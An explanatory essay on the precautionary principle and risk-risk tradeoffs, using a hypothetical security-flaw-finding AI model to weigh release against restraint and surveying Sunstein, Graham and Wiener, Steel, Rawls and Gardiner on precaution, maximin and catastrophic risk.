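# Does restricting AI create more danger than it prevents? Risk-risk tradeoffs and the objection that precaution defeats itself

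## What do precaution and a risk-risk tradeoff mean?

The precautionary principle is a rule for activities that might be harmful but have not been proven so. Governments wrote it into environmental agreements in the 1980s and 1990s, and it now comes up in disputes over whether to slow or restrict artificial intelligence. Critics, including the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that restrictions also carry risks, so a strict ban on taking risks would forbid the restrictions too. Policy analysts use the term "risk-risk tradeoff" for a choice in which reducing one risk increases another.

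Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. If the company releases it, hospitals and banks can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but criminals can use it to break into those systems. If the company holds it back, criminals can't use it, but the flaws remain, and a rival's model may expose them a few months later, before anyone has repaired them. Somebody may get hurt either way, and the company can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because that amounts to holding the model back.

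### The wording of the precautionary principle

A few words in the definition of the precautionary principle determine whether it is mild or drastic. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, places the definitions on a continuum from weak versions that no reasonable person could reject to strong versions that would overturn much of regulatory policy.

In OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), the official text kept by the commission for the north-east Atlantic, the governments around the North Sea accepted that protecting the sea from "the most dangerous substances" may require controls "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". This early wording was cautious. It covered one class of substances, presented controls only as a possibility, and relaxed only the demand for absolute clarity. The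 wording was firmer in OSPAR's *Hague Declaration* (1990), in which the participants undertook to act against persistent, toxic and accumulating substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The declaration doesn't require any particular measure. Whoever proposes one still has to argue that the threat is serious and that the measure is worth its cost, so the burden of proof stays roughly where it was.

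Strong versions move that burden. Sunstein traces them to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The final declaration of the 1994 "Seas at Risk" conference sets an even lower threshold, under which a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin, does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. It calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even if some causal relationships "are not fully established scientifically", and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

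The Wingspread statement is less absolute than its reputation, though. Its signatories did not say which measures to take, and they called for examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Sunstein quotes the statement without the word "fully" and stops before the passage on alternatives.

Under Rio, a government could not dismiss the danger of the flaw-finding model merely because no one had demonstrated it. Under Wingspread, the company would have to make the case that release is safe. Under the World Charter or "Seas at Risk", the model would probably not be released, since nobody fully understands the effects of a new model and there is always some small doubt.

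### Target risks, countervailing risks and the four kinds of tradeoff

None of these texts contains a method for weighing the harm a precaution itself might do. John Graham, a policy analyst, and Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, offered one in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which the measure creates or increases. If the company holds its model back, the target risk is that criminals will use it, and the countervailing risk is that defenders will leave flaws open that they would otherwise have closed.

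Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk falls on the same people as the target risk and whether it is the same type of harm. Rascoff and Revesz reproduce the resulting table in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, shown here with an everyday example in each box.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a ban on one sweetener suspected of causing cancer leads consumers to another | Risk substitution: aspirin eases a headache and upsets the stomach |
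| **Different people** | Risk transfer: passenger airbags save adults in crashes and kill children | Risk transformation: police chase a suspect to prevent crimes and run into a bystander |

The sweeteners were cyclamates and saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) gives figures for airbags and police chases ("iatrogenic" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment). By 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, which makes them an offset, since the people saved and the people killed were both drivers. In California, police began 8,074 chases in 1994. Of these, 1,983 ended in collisions, which killed 39 people, including 12 bystanders.

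The boxes matter because the tradeoffs get harder to weigh from one to the next. With an offset, one can simply subtract. A transfer raises a question of fairness, because the children did not agree to die so that adults might live. In a substitution, someone has to decide how many upset stomachs a headache is worth, and a transformation has both problems. *Solar radiation modification* (2022), an analysis of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, points out that one can always convert different harms to a common scale by weighting them, but that choosing the weights is a value judgment. Many AI tradeoffs are transformations. For example, a measure against cybercrime may protect companies and their customers while weakening a country against a military rival.

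One rule can also fall into several categories. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, his 1996 review of the book, Esty describes its chapter on American fuel-economy standards. Cars that burn less fuel are cheaper to run, so people drive more, which offsets part of the fuel saving. Manufacturers also met the standards by making cars smaller, and smaller cars protect their occupants less well in a crash.

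Wiener says explicitly that such a list does not prove that safety rules backfire. He does not vouch for every example, and he thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, though he concedes that this is hard to test. He also corrects a common error, which is to count workers' whole chance of an accident as a risk of cleaning up a toxic site. The risk from the cleanup is only the difference between that chance and the one they would have run in another job. Likewise, the harm from withholding the model includes only those attacks on unrepaired software that release would have prevented.

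Rascoff and Revesz make a more serious complaint, that risk tradeoff analysis counts the harmful side effects of regulation and leaves out the good ones, which biases it against regulating. For instance, tighter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts reduced air pollution as intended, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, replies that the 1995 book had already called for counting both kinds of side effect. That settles the matter in principle, but in practice people who oppose a measure still have an incentive to list its dangers and omit its side benefits, so the complaint remains a useful check on any argument against restraint.

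Not every tradeoff is permanent. Graham and Wiener borrow a curve from economics that shows how much protection against one risk a society can get for each level of protection against another. Weakening the airbag moves society along the curve, so fewer children die but more adults do. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant moves the whole curve outward, which makes both groups safer. Graham and Wiener call this a risk-superior move. For the flaw-finding model, one possible risk-superior move is for the company to run the model itself and report the flaws privately to the software's makers before anyone else gets access.

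The framework has no rule for how many side effects to trace. *Solar radiation modification* suggests continuing until the drawbacks of further study, including delay, outweigh the likely improvement to the decision. Which risk is labeled the "target" also depends on where the analyst starts. Someone who starts from the danger of misuse will regard withholding the model as the precaution, while someone who starts from unrepaired hospital software will regard releasing it as the precaution.

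### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Graham and Wiener use "risk" in its ordinary sense, to mean a possible harm together with its probability. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, following a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. In this sense, a person faces risk when she knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under Knightian uncertainty, she can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities. John Maynard Keynes's examples were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

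Ignorance is worse, because she cannot even list the possible outcomes. In *Tradeoffs*, Briggle mentions CFCs, refrigerant gases that provided cheap cooling and whose early users did not know they harmed health or the environment. Those users could not have weighed damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it yet.

In intermediate cases, an analyst may be confident that a probability lies between 1% and 10% but unable to say where in that range it falls.

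These distinctions matter because they determine which decision rules a person can use. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(option) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where v is the value of an outcome and p its probability. Someone who maximises expected value picks the option with the highest sum. Maximin needs no probabilities. It is the rule of looking only at the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

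The two rules can disagree about the flaw-finding model. The numbers here are invented, and a higher number is better.

| | Attackers get no equal model of their own | Attackers soon get an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | −100 | +40 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −60 |

Release arms attackers if they would otherwise have nothing as good. But if they are about to get an equal model anyway, release gives defenders a head start, and holding back leaves defenders exposed. Let p be the probability that attackers soon get an equal model. The expected value of release is −100(1 − p) + 40p, or −100 + 140p, and that of holding back is −60p. Release has the higher expected value whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the expected value is +26 for release and −54 for holding back.

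Maximin still favours holding back at p = 0.9, because −60 is better than −100 and the rule ignores p. That looks foolish when p is known, which is why defenders of maximin restrict it to special conditions. It is less clearly foolish when p is unknown, because the expected values cannot then be calculated. Knowing a range for p may be enough to compare them. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9, release has the higher expected value throughout the range, but if p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the answer depends on where in the range it lies, which nobody knows. Both rules fail when some possibilities are unknown, because the table may lack a column for them.

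Maximin does not inherently favour restraint. If we changed the −60 to −120, on the assumption that an attack on undefended systems could be worse than anything release would cause, the same rule would favour release.

### Kinds of restraint

"Hold back" in that table stands for one of several policies of restraint. Restraint can mean any measure that slows, forbids or sets conditions on the development or release of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These measures differ in what they stop and who must follow them.

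In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops making its models more capable while others carry on. In a verified international pause, the leading countries stop together and have some way to check on one another. A unilateral pause lets rivals catch up or pull ahead, which can happen under a verified pause only if someone cheats without being caught. Either kind could leave an overhang, meaning that computing power and methods accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

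Under licensing, an authority decides what a developer has to show before it may train or release a model, much as medicines regulators do with drugs. Any developer that meets the conditions may proceed. Of all the measures, licensing is closest to the Wingspread statement, because the applicant carries the burden of proof. How much it slows development depends almost entirely on the conditions, which can make a licence anything from a formality to a ban.

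The company with the flaw-finding model was considering delayed release. It had already built the model and could keep using it and training its successor while outsiders waited, though it might give the defenders of important systems early access. Such a delay does little to slow a race to build better models, but it can keep useful tools from defenders and from safety researchers outside the company.

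Pacing means slowing advances in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. One way would be to cap how much more computing power each new model may use than the last. The danger from rivals would depend on whether a single developer adopted the cap or governments agreed on it.

Arguments about "restricting AI" often fail to distinguish between these measures. The warning that rivals will take the lead applies most strongly to a unilateral pause, and hardly at all to a delayed release during which training continues. The warning that defenders will lack tools applies directly to a delayed release, but to a pause only to the extent that better models would have become available during it. A critic who raises both warnings against one proposal has to show that it stops both training and access.

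## Why do critics say that precaution defeats itself?

Critics who warn about rivals or undefended hospitals object to particular restrictions, but Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to the rule that people cite to justify restrictions in general. He thinks the precautionary principle, applied consistently, gives no guidance at all, because it forbids regulating, leaving things alone and everything in between. This is a different objection from the complaint that the principle leads to too much regulation.

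### The argument step by step

Sunstein regards the weak versions of the principle as truisms and leaves them out. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. His argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong precaution forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown that the step is safe.
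2. Allowing a risky activity might cause serious harm.
3. Regulating the activity might cause serious harm too, because regulation can take away benefits, push people towards dangerous substitutes or make them poorer.
4. Partial regulation carries some of both dangers.
5. Nobody can show that any of these steps is safe.
6. Therefore, strong precaution forbids all of them.

The company with the flaw-finding model would be stuck in the same way, whether it released the model or held it back. Giving the model only to hospitals would not help, since a hospital could leak it and the banks would still not have it.

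The defense of precaution as a kind of insurance fails when the precaution could itself cause a disaster, because people who buy insurance give up only money they can spare. Sunstein accepts that insurance itself makes sense. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average.

Sunstein supports the third premise, an empirical claim, with cases. He doesn't have to show that regulating does more harm than it prevents, or even that it is likely to do harm. Strong precaution takes speculative harms seriously, so a speculative harm from a regulation is enough to count against that regulation.

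### Drugs, crops, insecticides and drinking water

Drug approval is the most familiar case. A regulator that demands long trials keeps some dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients whom a good drug would have saved die during the delay, which critics call the drug lag. New drugs can also do serious harm. Peterson, in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a London trial in March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers received a new antibody, TGN1412, and soon became critically ill. Five went home within a month, and the sixth stayed in hospital for two months more. Deaths caused by delay are less visible than these injuries because nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a drug. Sunstein asks whether it is "precautionary" to require extensive testing or to do the opposite.

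Genetically modified food raises the same question. Opponents fear ecological damage and harm to health. Supporters expect cheaper and healthier food, such as "golden rice", which could greatly benefit people in poor countries. Sunstein argues that some people may die without these benefits, and that under a strong precautionary principle this possibility counts against a ban, though he doesn't claim that the benefits will arrive.

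Sunstein thinks a ban on the insecticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries. In some poor countries, though, DDT is the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria, so a ban there could lead to more deaths. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, avoids this dilemma by restricting DDT but letting countries use it against disease-carrying insects. The treaty's statement of aims refers to the precautionary approach, so its negotiators evidently did not find precaution paralysing.

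The relocations after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 show how a protective measure can harm the people it protects. Soviet authorities moved more than 100,000 people out that year and over 200,000 in later years. The moves reduced people's exposure to radiation, but people also lost their homes, jobs and neighbours. By the time of the later moves, there was less radiation left to avoid.

In other cases the regulation pushes people towards a substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and the substitutes for asbestos carry their own risks. In the American dispute over arsenic in drinking water, the regulation might have increased the harm it was meant to reduce. The government proposed lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies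 to close, and that their customers had then dug private wells. Natural arsenic levels in parts of the country reached 700 parts per billion or more.

Several of these dilemmas look less severe if there is a third option. For instance, the government could have subsidised the small water companies, which would have kept their customers from using wells. But a subsidy costs money, and Sunstein thinks that spending money can also cause deaths.

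### How many lives does a regulation cost?

Richer people tend to be healthier, partly because they can buy better food, housing and medical care. An expensive regulation leaves people with less money, so it may cause deaths that nobody connects with it. Economists have estimated how much spending leads to one such death. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from $7 million to $50 million, including $15 million from a study he considers one of the most careful. He also cites a finding that the effect is twice as large when the cost falls on the poorest fifth of people as when it falls on the richest fifth.

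Later estimates are higher. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (Viscusi, 1994) had already put the threshold at $30 million to $70 million, and *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raises it to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million. The arsenic limit would have cost a little over $200 million a year, so the choice of estimate makes a large difference.

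| Estimate | Spending that leads to one death | Deaths implied by $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate in Sunstein | $7 million | about 29 |
| "Careful" study in Sunstein | $15 million | about 13 |
| Viscusi | $30–70 million | 3 to 7 |
| Broughel and Viscusi | $83.1–133.8 million | about 2 |

(The dollars come from different years. Correcting for inflation would raise the last figure to about three.)

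The new limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. If it saved six, the lowest estimate implies that it would have killed nearly five people for each one it saved. Broughel and Viscusi's estimate implies that it would still have saved more people than it killed.

One reason for the spread is method. The direct method compares people's incomes with their death rates, but illness also makes people poor, so the comparison can mistake an effect of bad health for a cause of it. *Death by Regulation* therefore prefers an indirect method, which Viscusi's formula expresses:

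spending that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of extra income spent on health

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people will pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this value is $10 million and that people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health. A regulation that costs them $100 million then reduces their health spending by $10 million, which would have prevented one death.

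Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the figures, and he acknowledges that economists dispute whether the effect exists. He infers only that reasonable people believe in it, so the worst case for a precaution costing $200 million is perhaps 30 deaths. Under strong precaution, that is enough to forbid the spending. The inference works against strong precaution, but it is a poor argument against any particular regulation, because there the size of the effect matters, and later estimates of it are much smaller.

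### Why the principle seems to give advice

If strong precaution forbids everything, it is odd that governments and campaigners think they can use it to make decisions. Sunstein argues that they think so because they see only some of the risks, and he draws on psychology to explain which ones they miss.

People dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In experiments, people who started out with a coffee mug or a pair of binoculars valued it far more than people who didn't have one. A new technology's possible harms feel like losses, while its possible benefits are gains nobody has received yet, so a person thinking about precaution tends to notice only the harms. Many people also believe that nature is benign, so they worry more about pesticides than about sunlight, which causes skin cancer.

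People also judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of well-known men and women. When the men on a list were more famous than the women, people thought it contained more men, and vice versa. Most people know that arsenic is a poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that an arsenic limit could send people to worse wells.

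Strong feelings can make people almost ignore probability. In one experiment, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

If Sunstein is right, we would expect countries to differ in which risks they guard against rather than in how cautious they are overall, and he cites some evidence that they do. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

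Sunstein first says that people fear nuclear power because it is a newer, unfamiliar risk. A few pages later, he says they overrate the risk because it is familiar and comes readily to mind. A theory that can explain the same fear in both ways doesn't predict much. He also lists biases that lead people to take too few precautions, including short-sightedness, unrealistic optimism and a tendency to treat risks as tiny to avoid anxiety. Psychology may explain why someone overlooked a risk, but it can't show whether the precaution she supported was a mistake.

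### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that precaution usually leads to the wrong choice, whereas Sunstein thinks that strong precaution gives no guidance at all. Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means learning from errors how to recover and come back in better shape. Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

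The argument is partly about knowledge. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes a society in which many people try many small things. Some of them come to harm, but everyone else learns where the hazards are before committing to a response. A central authority that blocks these attempts also prevents that learning. The profile of Wildavsky at Contemporary Thinkers gives two examples. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead to a replacement that people know much less about. And a regulation that makes today's "safest" practice compulsory prevents the experiments that would have produced a safer one.

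Wealth also matters, because a richer society can better afford to recover from accidents. Wildavsky inferred that a safety regulation should at least save more people than it kills, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation.

Wildavsky held to this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within days he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), arguing that Americans had become afraid of risk in almost every area of life at once. He thought the cause lay more in people's perception than in the risks themselves, which were unlikely to have risen so fast in so many areas.

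Trial and error works well when errors are small, show up quickly and have causes that people can identify. Asbestos met none of these conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites it as a harm whose cause scientists established only when it was often too late to prevent severe damage. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Daniel Steel surveyed the historical record and found numerous cases in which a lack of precaution caused severe harm, and relatively few in which excessive precaution blocked or delayed something useful. This comparison has a weakness, because the victims of asbestos are easier to count than the people who would have benefited from an invention nobody made. Still, it is evidence against a general preference for learning from accidents. Even Wildavsky accepted preventing some large-scale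 harms.

### Does the objection hit only a straw man?

Defenders often reply that nobody holds the principle Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall makes a version of this reply. He says the argument tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal.

He is largely right about the first assumption, since most versions of the principle mention serious harm, although a few do not. But the argument doesn't need the second. Strong precaution, as Sunstein defines it, doesn't weigh risks against each other, so a small risk from regulating blocks the regulation just as a large one does. Whether the risks are equal matters only if the principle allows weighing, and Sunstein thinks a principle amended to allow it has lost most of what made it distinctive.

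A defender can instead fall back on a weak version, such as the Rio Declaration. Sunstein accepts that version but thinks it has almost no content. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the name "dilemma objection" for the charge that weak versions are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. Sunstein himself supplies a reason to doubt that weak versions are trivial. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans took a position that weak versions reject, agreeing that nobody should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

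Steel also interprets the weak version as a rule about which decision rules are acceptable. It excludes any rule under which uncertainty can block action. Suppose an agency will act only after someone has shown that the expected benefits of a precaution exceed its expected costs. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, the agency will never act. On Steel's reading, the weak version forbids the agency to use this rule, but it doesn't say which precaution to take.

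### Would a threshold of evidence help?

In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) defend the stronger, prescriptive versions of the principle. One of the charges is that it forces people to worry about absurdly unlikely dangers. They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives a person one chance in 10¹⁹ of cancer over a 70-year life. A principle that banned it would be ridiculous, but they could find no authoritative version that goes so far. They propose stating how much evidence is needed to trigger a precaution, or ignoring any danger whose probability falls below a fixed minimum. For the second method, a regulator needs to know only whether the probability is below that minimum, which is much less than she would need to know to calculate expected values.

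A threshold of evidence removes some countervailing risks. For example, it would exclude the far-fetched objection that a vaccine rule's paperwork might start a war. But the strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, already applies only to risks with some scientific plausibility. And as Steel points out, precaution still defeats itself when the evidence of harm from the precaution also meets the threshold. The link between malaria and a lack of insecticide would pass any reasonable test of evidence.

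The second relevant charge is that precaution creates new risks. Sandin and colleagues use the example of a poor country that gives up pesticides to protect its environment and then faces crop failure and famine. They blame the way people framed the decision. Someone who considers pesticides without considering food will choose badly under any rule, including maximising expected value. They propose widening the frame and applying the precautionary principle to precautions too.

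This is good advice, but it doesn't answer Sunstein, who applied the principle to its own measures and found that it led to paralysis. Someone who maximises expected value gets a better answer by widening the frame, because she can add the famine to her calculation. But someone who follows strong precaution then faces two prohibitions, one on using pesticides and one on giving them up.

Sandin later argued for considering a narrower set of risks. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, he said, the prescription is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is outside that context. Steel rejects this because a hospital deciding when to prescribe antibiotics has every reason to consider resistance. Leaving it out would be an example of the tunnel vision that Sunstein describes.

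Peterson, who co-wrote that defence, later turned against the principle. Unlike Sunstein, he argues that every serious version, used as a rule for decisions, conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall replies that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Precaution is mainly for situations in which people lack some of these.

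### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks the charge of incoherence can be answered by proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the seriousness and plausibility of the threat. Other defenders had said as much, but too vaguely to answer the charge. The principle has many versions, he observes, and each combines a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. One version is "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible." He then sets two conditions. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also condemn it. Efficiency requires that people prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass the first condition.

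Take a version with the following parts, which allows us to run the test on two cases:

- **Harm:** severe harm to millions of people.
- **Evidence:** a scientifically plausible way in which the activity could cause it.
- **Remedy:** restrict the activity substantially.

This version of the precautionary principle calls for restricting the unlimited burning of fossil fuels, because the mechanism of harm is well understood and many millions of people could suffer severely. If the restriction is a carbon tax, the tax has to pass the same test, and Steel argues that it does. An effective tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe. Sunstein's third premise is still true here, because the tax might harm someone, but the harm isn't of the kind that triggers this version of the principle.

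Applied to nuclear power, this version rules out running reactors if a meltdown near a large city could severely harm millions of people. It also rules out closing them if the country would burn coal instead, because the first case showed that it restricts fossil fuels. One country's coal would only add to the warming, but the same is true of all the fuel this version restricts. Closing the reactors therefore fails the consistency test, so this version can't justify it.

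Sunstein would declare the principle useless at this point, but Steel would look for another version of it or another measure. The country could build stronger containment around its reactors, which would reduce the danger of a meltdown without any need for coal. It could also close the reactors if it had enough wind and solar power to replace them. Sunstein objects in a footnote that solar power raised problems of feasibility and expense, which was fair in 2002. When such facts change, the same version of the principle can lead to a different recommendation. Sometimes no version can consistently recommend a measure. Steel says that if this is true of a preemptive war in the circumstances of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the principle can't justify one.

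The weak point of the test is the word "catastrophe". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what makes something an economic catastrophe, and how to compare it with a catastrophe for health. The answer may depend on which estimate of deaths per dollar is used. One per cent of a world economy of about $100 trillion is $1 trillion a year. At $7 million per death, that implies over 140,000 deaths a year, or a million in seven years, and the carbon tax might fail the test. At $108.5 million, the midpoint of Broughel and Viscusi's range, it implies about 9,000 a year. These are American estimates, so applying them to the whole world is very rough, but whether a version of the principle rules out one side or both can depend on a disputed number.

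### Which forms of precaution fail

The objection defeats any rule that forbids a step merely because it might cause harm, if regulations count as steps. A believer in strong precaution could deny that they do. The "Seas at Risk" and Wingspread texts both use the word "activity". If a ban is not an activity, these texts favour bans without contradicting themselves.

But defenders of a one-sided rule then have to explain why a death caused by banning a medicine matters less than a death caused by approving one. Some philosophers argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that this argument works against regulators, because a government that imposes a ban is acting, and so causes the deaths that follow. Without a better reason for treating the deaths differently, a one-sided rule may avoid incoherence, but it is arbitrary.

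The objection does not apply to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration. It also fails against a version with a high threshold of harm when only one side of the choice reaches that threshold. If both sides reach it and no other version or measure passes, the principle cannot guide the choice, and people have to compare the two dangers directly, as Sunstein wanted from the start.

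Someone who defends an AI restriction as a precaution therefore has to say what harm and what evidence justify it, and then hold the restriction to the same standard. A critic who calls the restriction self-defeating has to show that the countervailing risk also meets that standard, not just list things that might go wrong.

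## What exception do these critics make for catastrophes?

In 2006, a few years after attacking strong precaution, Sunstein proposed two narrower precautionary principles, one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophic harm. Several other critics of precaution make a similar exception for catastrophes. The critics disagree about what should trigger it, so a danger can qualify under one critic's test and fail another's.

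### Irreversible harm and the price of waiting

Sunstein argues that when a possible harm would be permanent, and regulators know little about how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. He compares this to buying a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price in the future. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

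The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the reasoning in 1974 for land that someone could develop or leave wild. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. If the government expects to learn something useful in the meantime, a comparison of average benefits understates the case for waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would earn 30 in each of the next two decades by clearing a forest for farmland. If it keeps the forest, a drug company will pay it 20 to study a plant there during the first decade. The plant has a 30% chance of yielding a drug, which would make the standing forest worth 80 in the second decade. Otherwise the forest will earn nothing more.

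| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Keep it for a decade, then clear it whatever the study finds | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Keep it for a decade, then decide | 20 | (0.3 × 80) + (0.7 × 30) = 45 | 65 |

Without the study's results, the forest's expected value in the second decade would be only 24 (0.3 × 80), so the government would do better to clear it. The results let the government change its plan in the one case where that pays:

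option value = chance of good news × gain from changing the plan = 0.3 × (80 − 30) = 15

The government gives up 10 in the first decade to get this option, but waiting still leaves it 5 better off than clearing now. If the chance of a drug were below 20%, waiting would leave it worse off.

Someone who simply maximises expected value, with no special fear of bad outcomes, would also wait, so Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm is largely a reminder to do cost-benefit analysis properly. The principle is also less helpful than the example suggests, because Sunstein intends it for cases in which regulators don't know the probabilities. Without the 30%, nobody can say whether 10 is too much to give up.

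Sunstein himself points out that irreversible losses usually lie on all sides. A country that builds new power plants to cut its emissions can't get the money back if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than it feared. In the forest example, suppose a railway company will build the line that farmers need this year or never. Keeping the forest then means losing the farmland for good, so keeping it is worth only 20 + 24 = 44, against 60 for clearing. The company with the flaw-finding model can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded, which is a reason to wait. But if criminals attack a hospital with unrepaired software while the company waits, any deaths that result are also irreversible.

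### Why catastrophes might deserve special treatment

Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm calls for special precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of an enormous loss. One chance in a thousand of 100 million deaths amounts, on average, to 100,000 deaths, but it may attract less concern than a plane crash.
- Politicians put off precautions whose costs come at once and whose benefits come decades later.
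- Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, and regulators may then reasonably fall back on maximin.

Political delay and the neglect of huge losses are both mistakes by the standard of expected value, so correcting them requires no new principle. People also make the opposite mistake. In the electric-shock experiment, fear made them almost ignore the probability of a shock, so they may well give a vivid catastrophe too much attention. Only the argument from missing probabilities justifies departing from expected value, and it depends on showing when maximin is reasonable.

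### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for his principles of a just society. He did not recommend it for ordinary decisions. He thought it plausible in situations with three features:

1. The person choosing can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
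2. She cares very little about anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

In Rawls's view, the case for maximin is strongest when all three features are present to the highest degree.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. He imagines someone choosing between option A, where she will either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where she will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea how likely each outcome is, B is the sensible choice, because another $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. But if she knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, and she valued her life at $10 million, she would regard that risk as equivalent to losing $1 and might well pick A.

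Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Without this requirement, maximin would be useless, since anyone can imagine a terrible outcome for any option, such as a piano falling on the person who goes to collect her $50. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers insurance an everyday example of his principle. He thinks climate change fits too, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable.

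Sunstein doubts that climate change meets the condition that people care little about gains. Drastic cuts in emissions would raise energy prices, and probably unemployment and poverty too, and people care a great deal about those. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading by Aldred under which the condition could still hold. On his reading, people "care little" about gains if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A society could then value cheap energy highly and still refuse to risk catastrophe for it. This reading allows for expensive precautions, but only if no gain can outweigh the bad outcome. Most people don't think that way about their own deaths, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a restaurant.

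McKinnon, whose argument the same encyclopedia summarises, compares the worst outcomes of taking and not taking precautions against a climate catastrophe. If a country takes precautions against a catastrophe that would never have come, it has wasted money, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure". If it takes none and the catastrophe comes, survival on Earth could become very difficult or impossible, which she calls "Methane Nightmare". She argues that justice towards future generations requires people to avoid the second outcome, even though nobody can say how likely it is. Wasting money may also cause deaths, but even the most pessimistic estimate of deaths from a carbon tax falls far short of that outcome.

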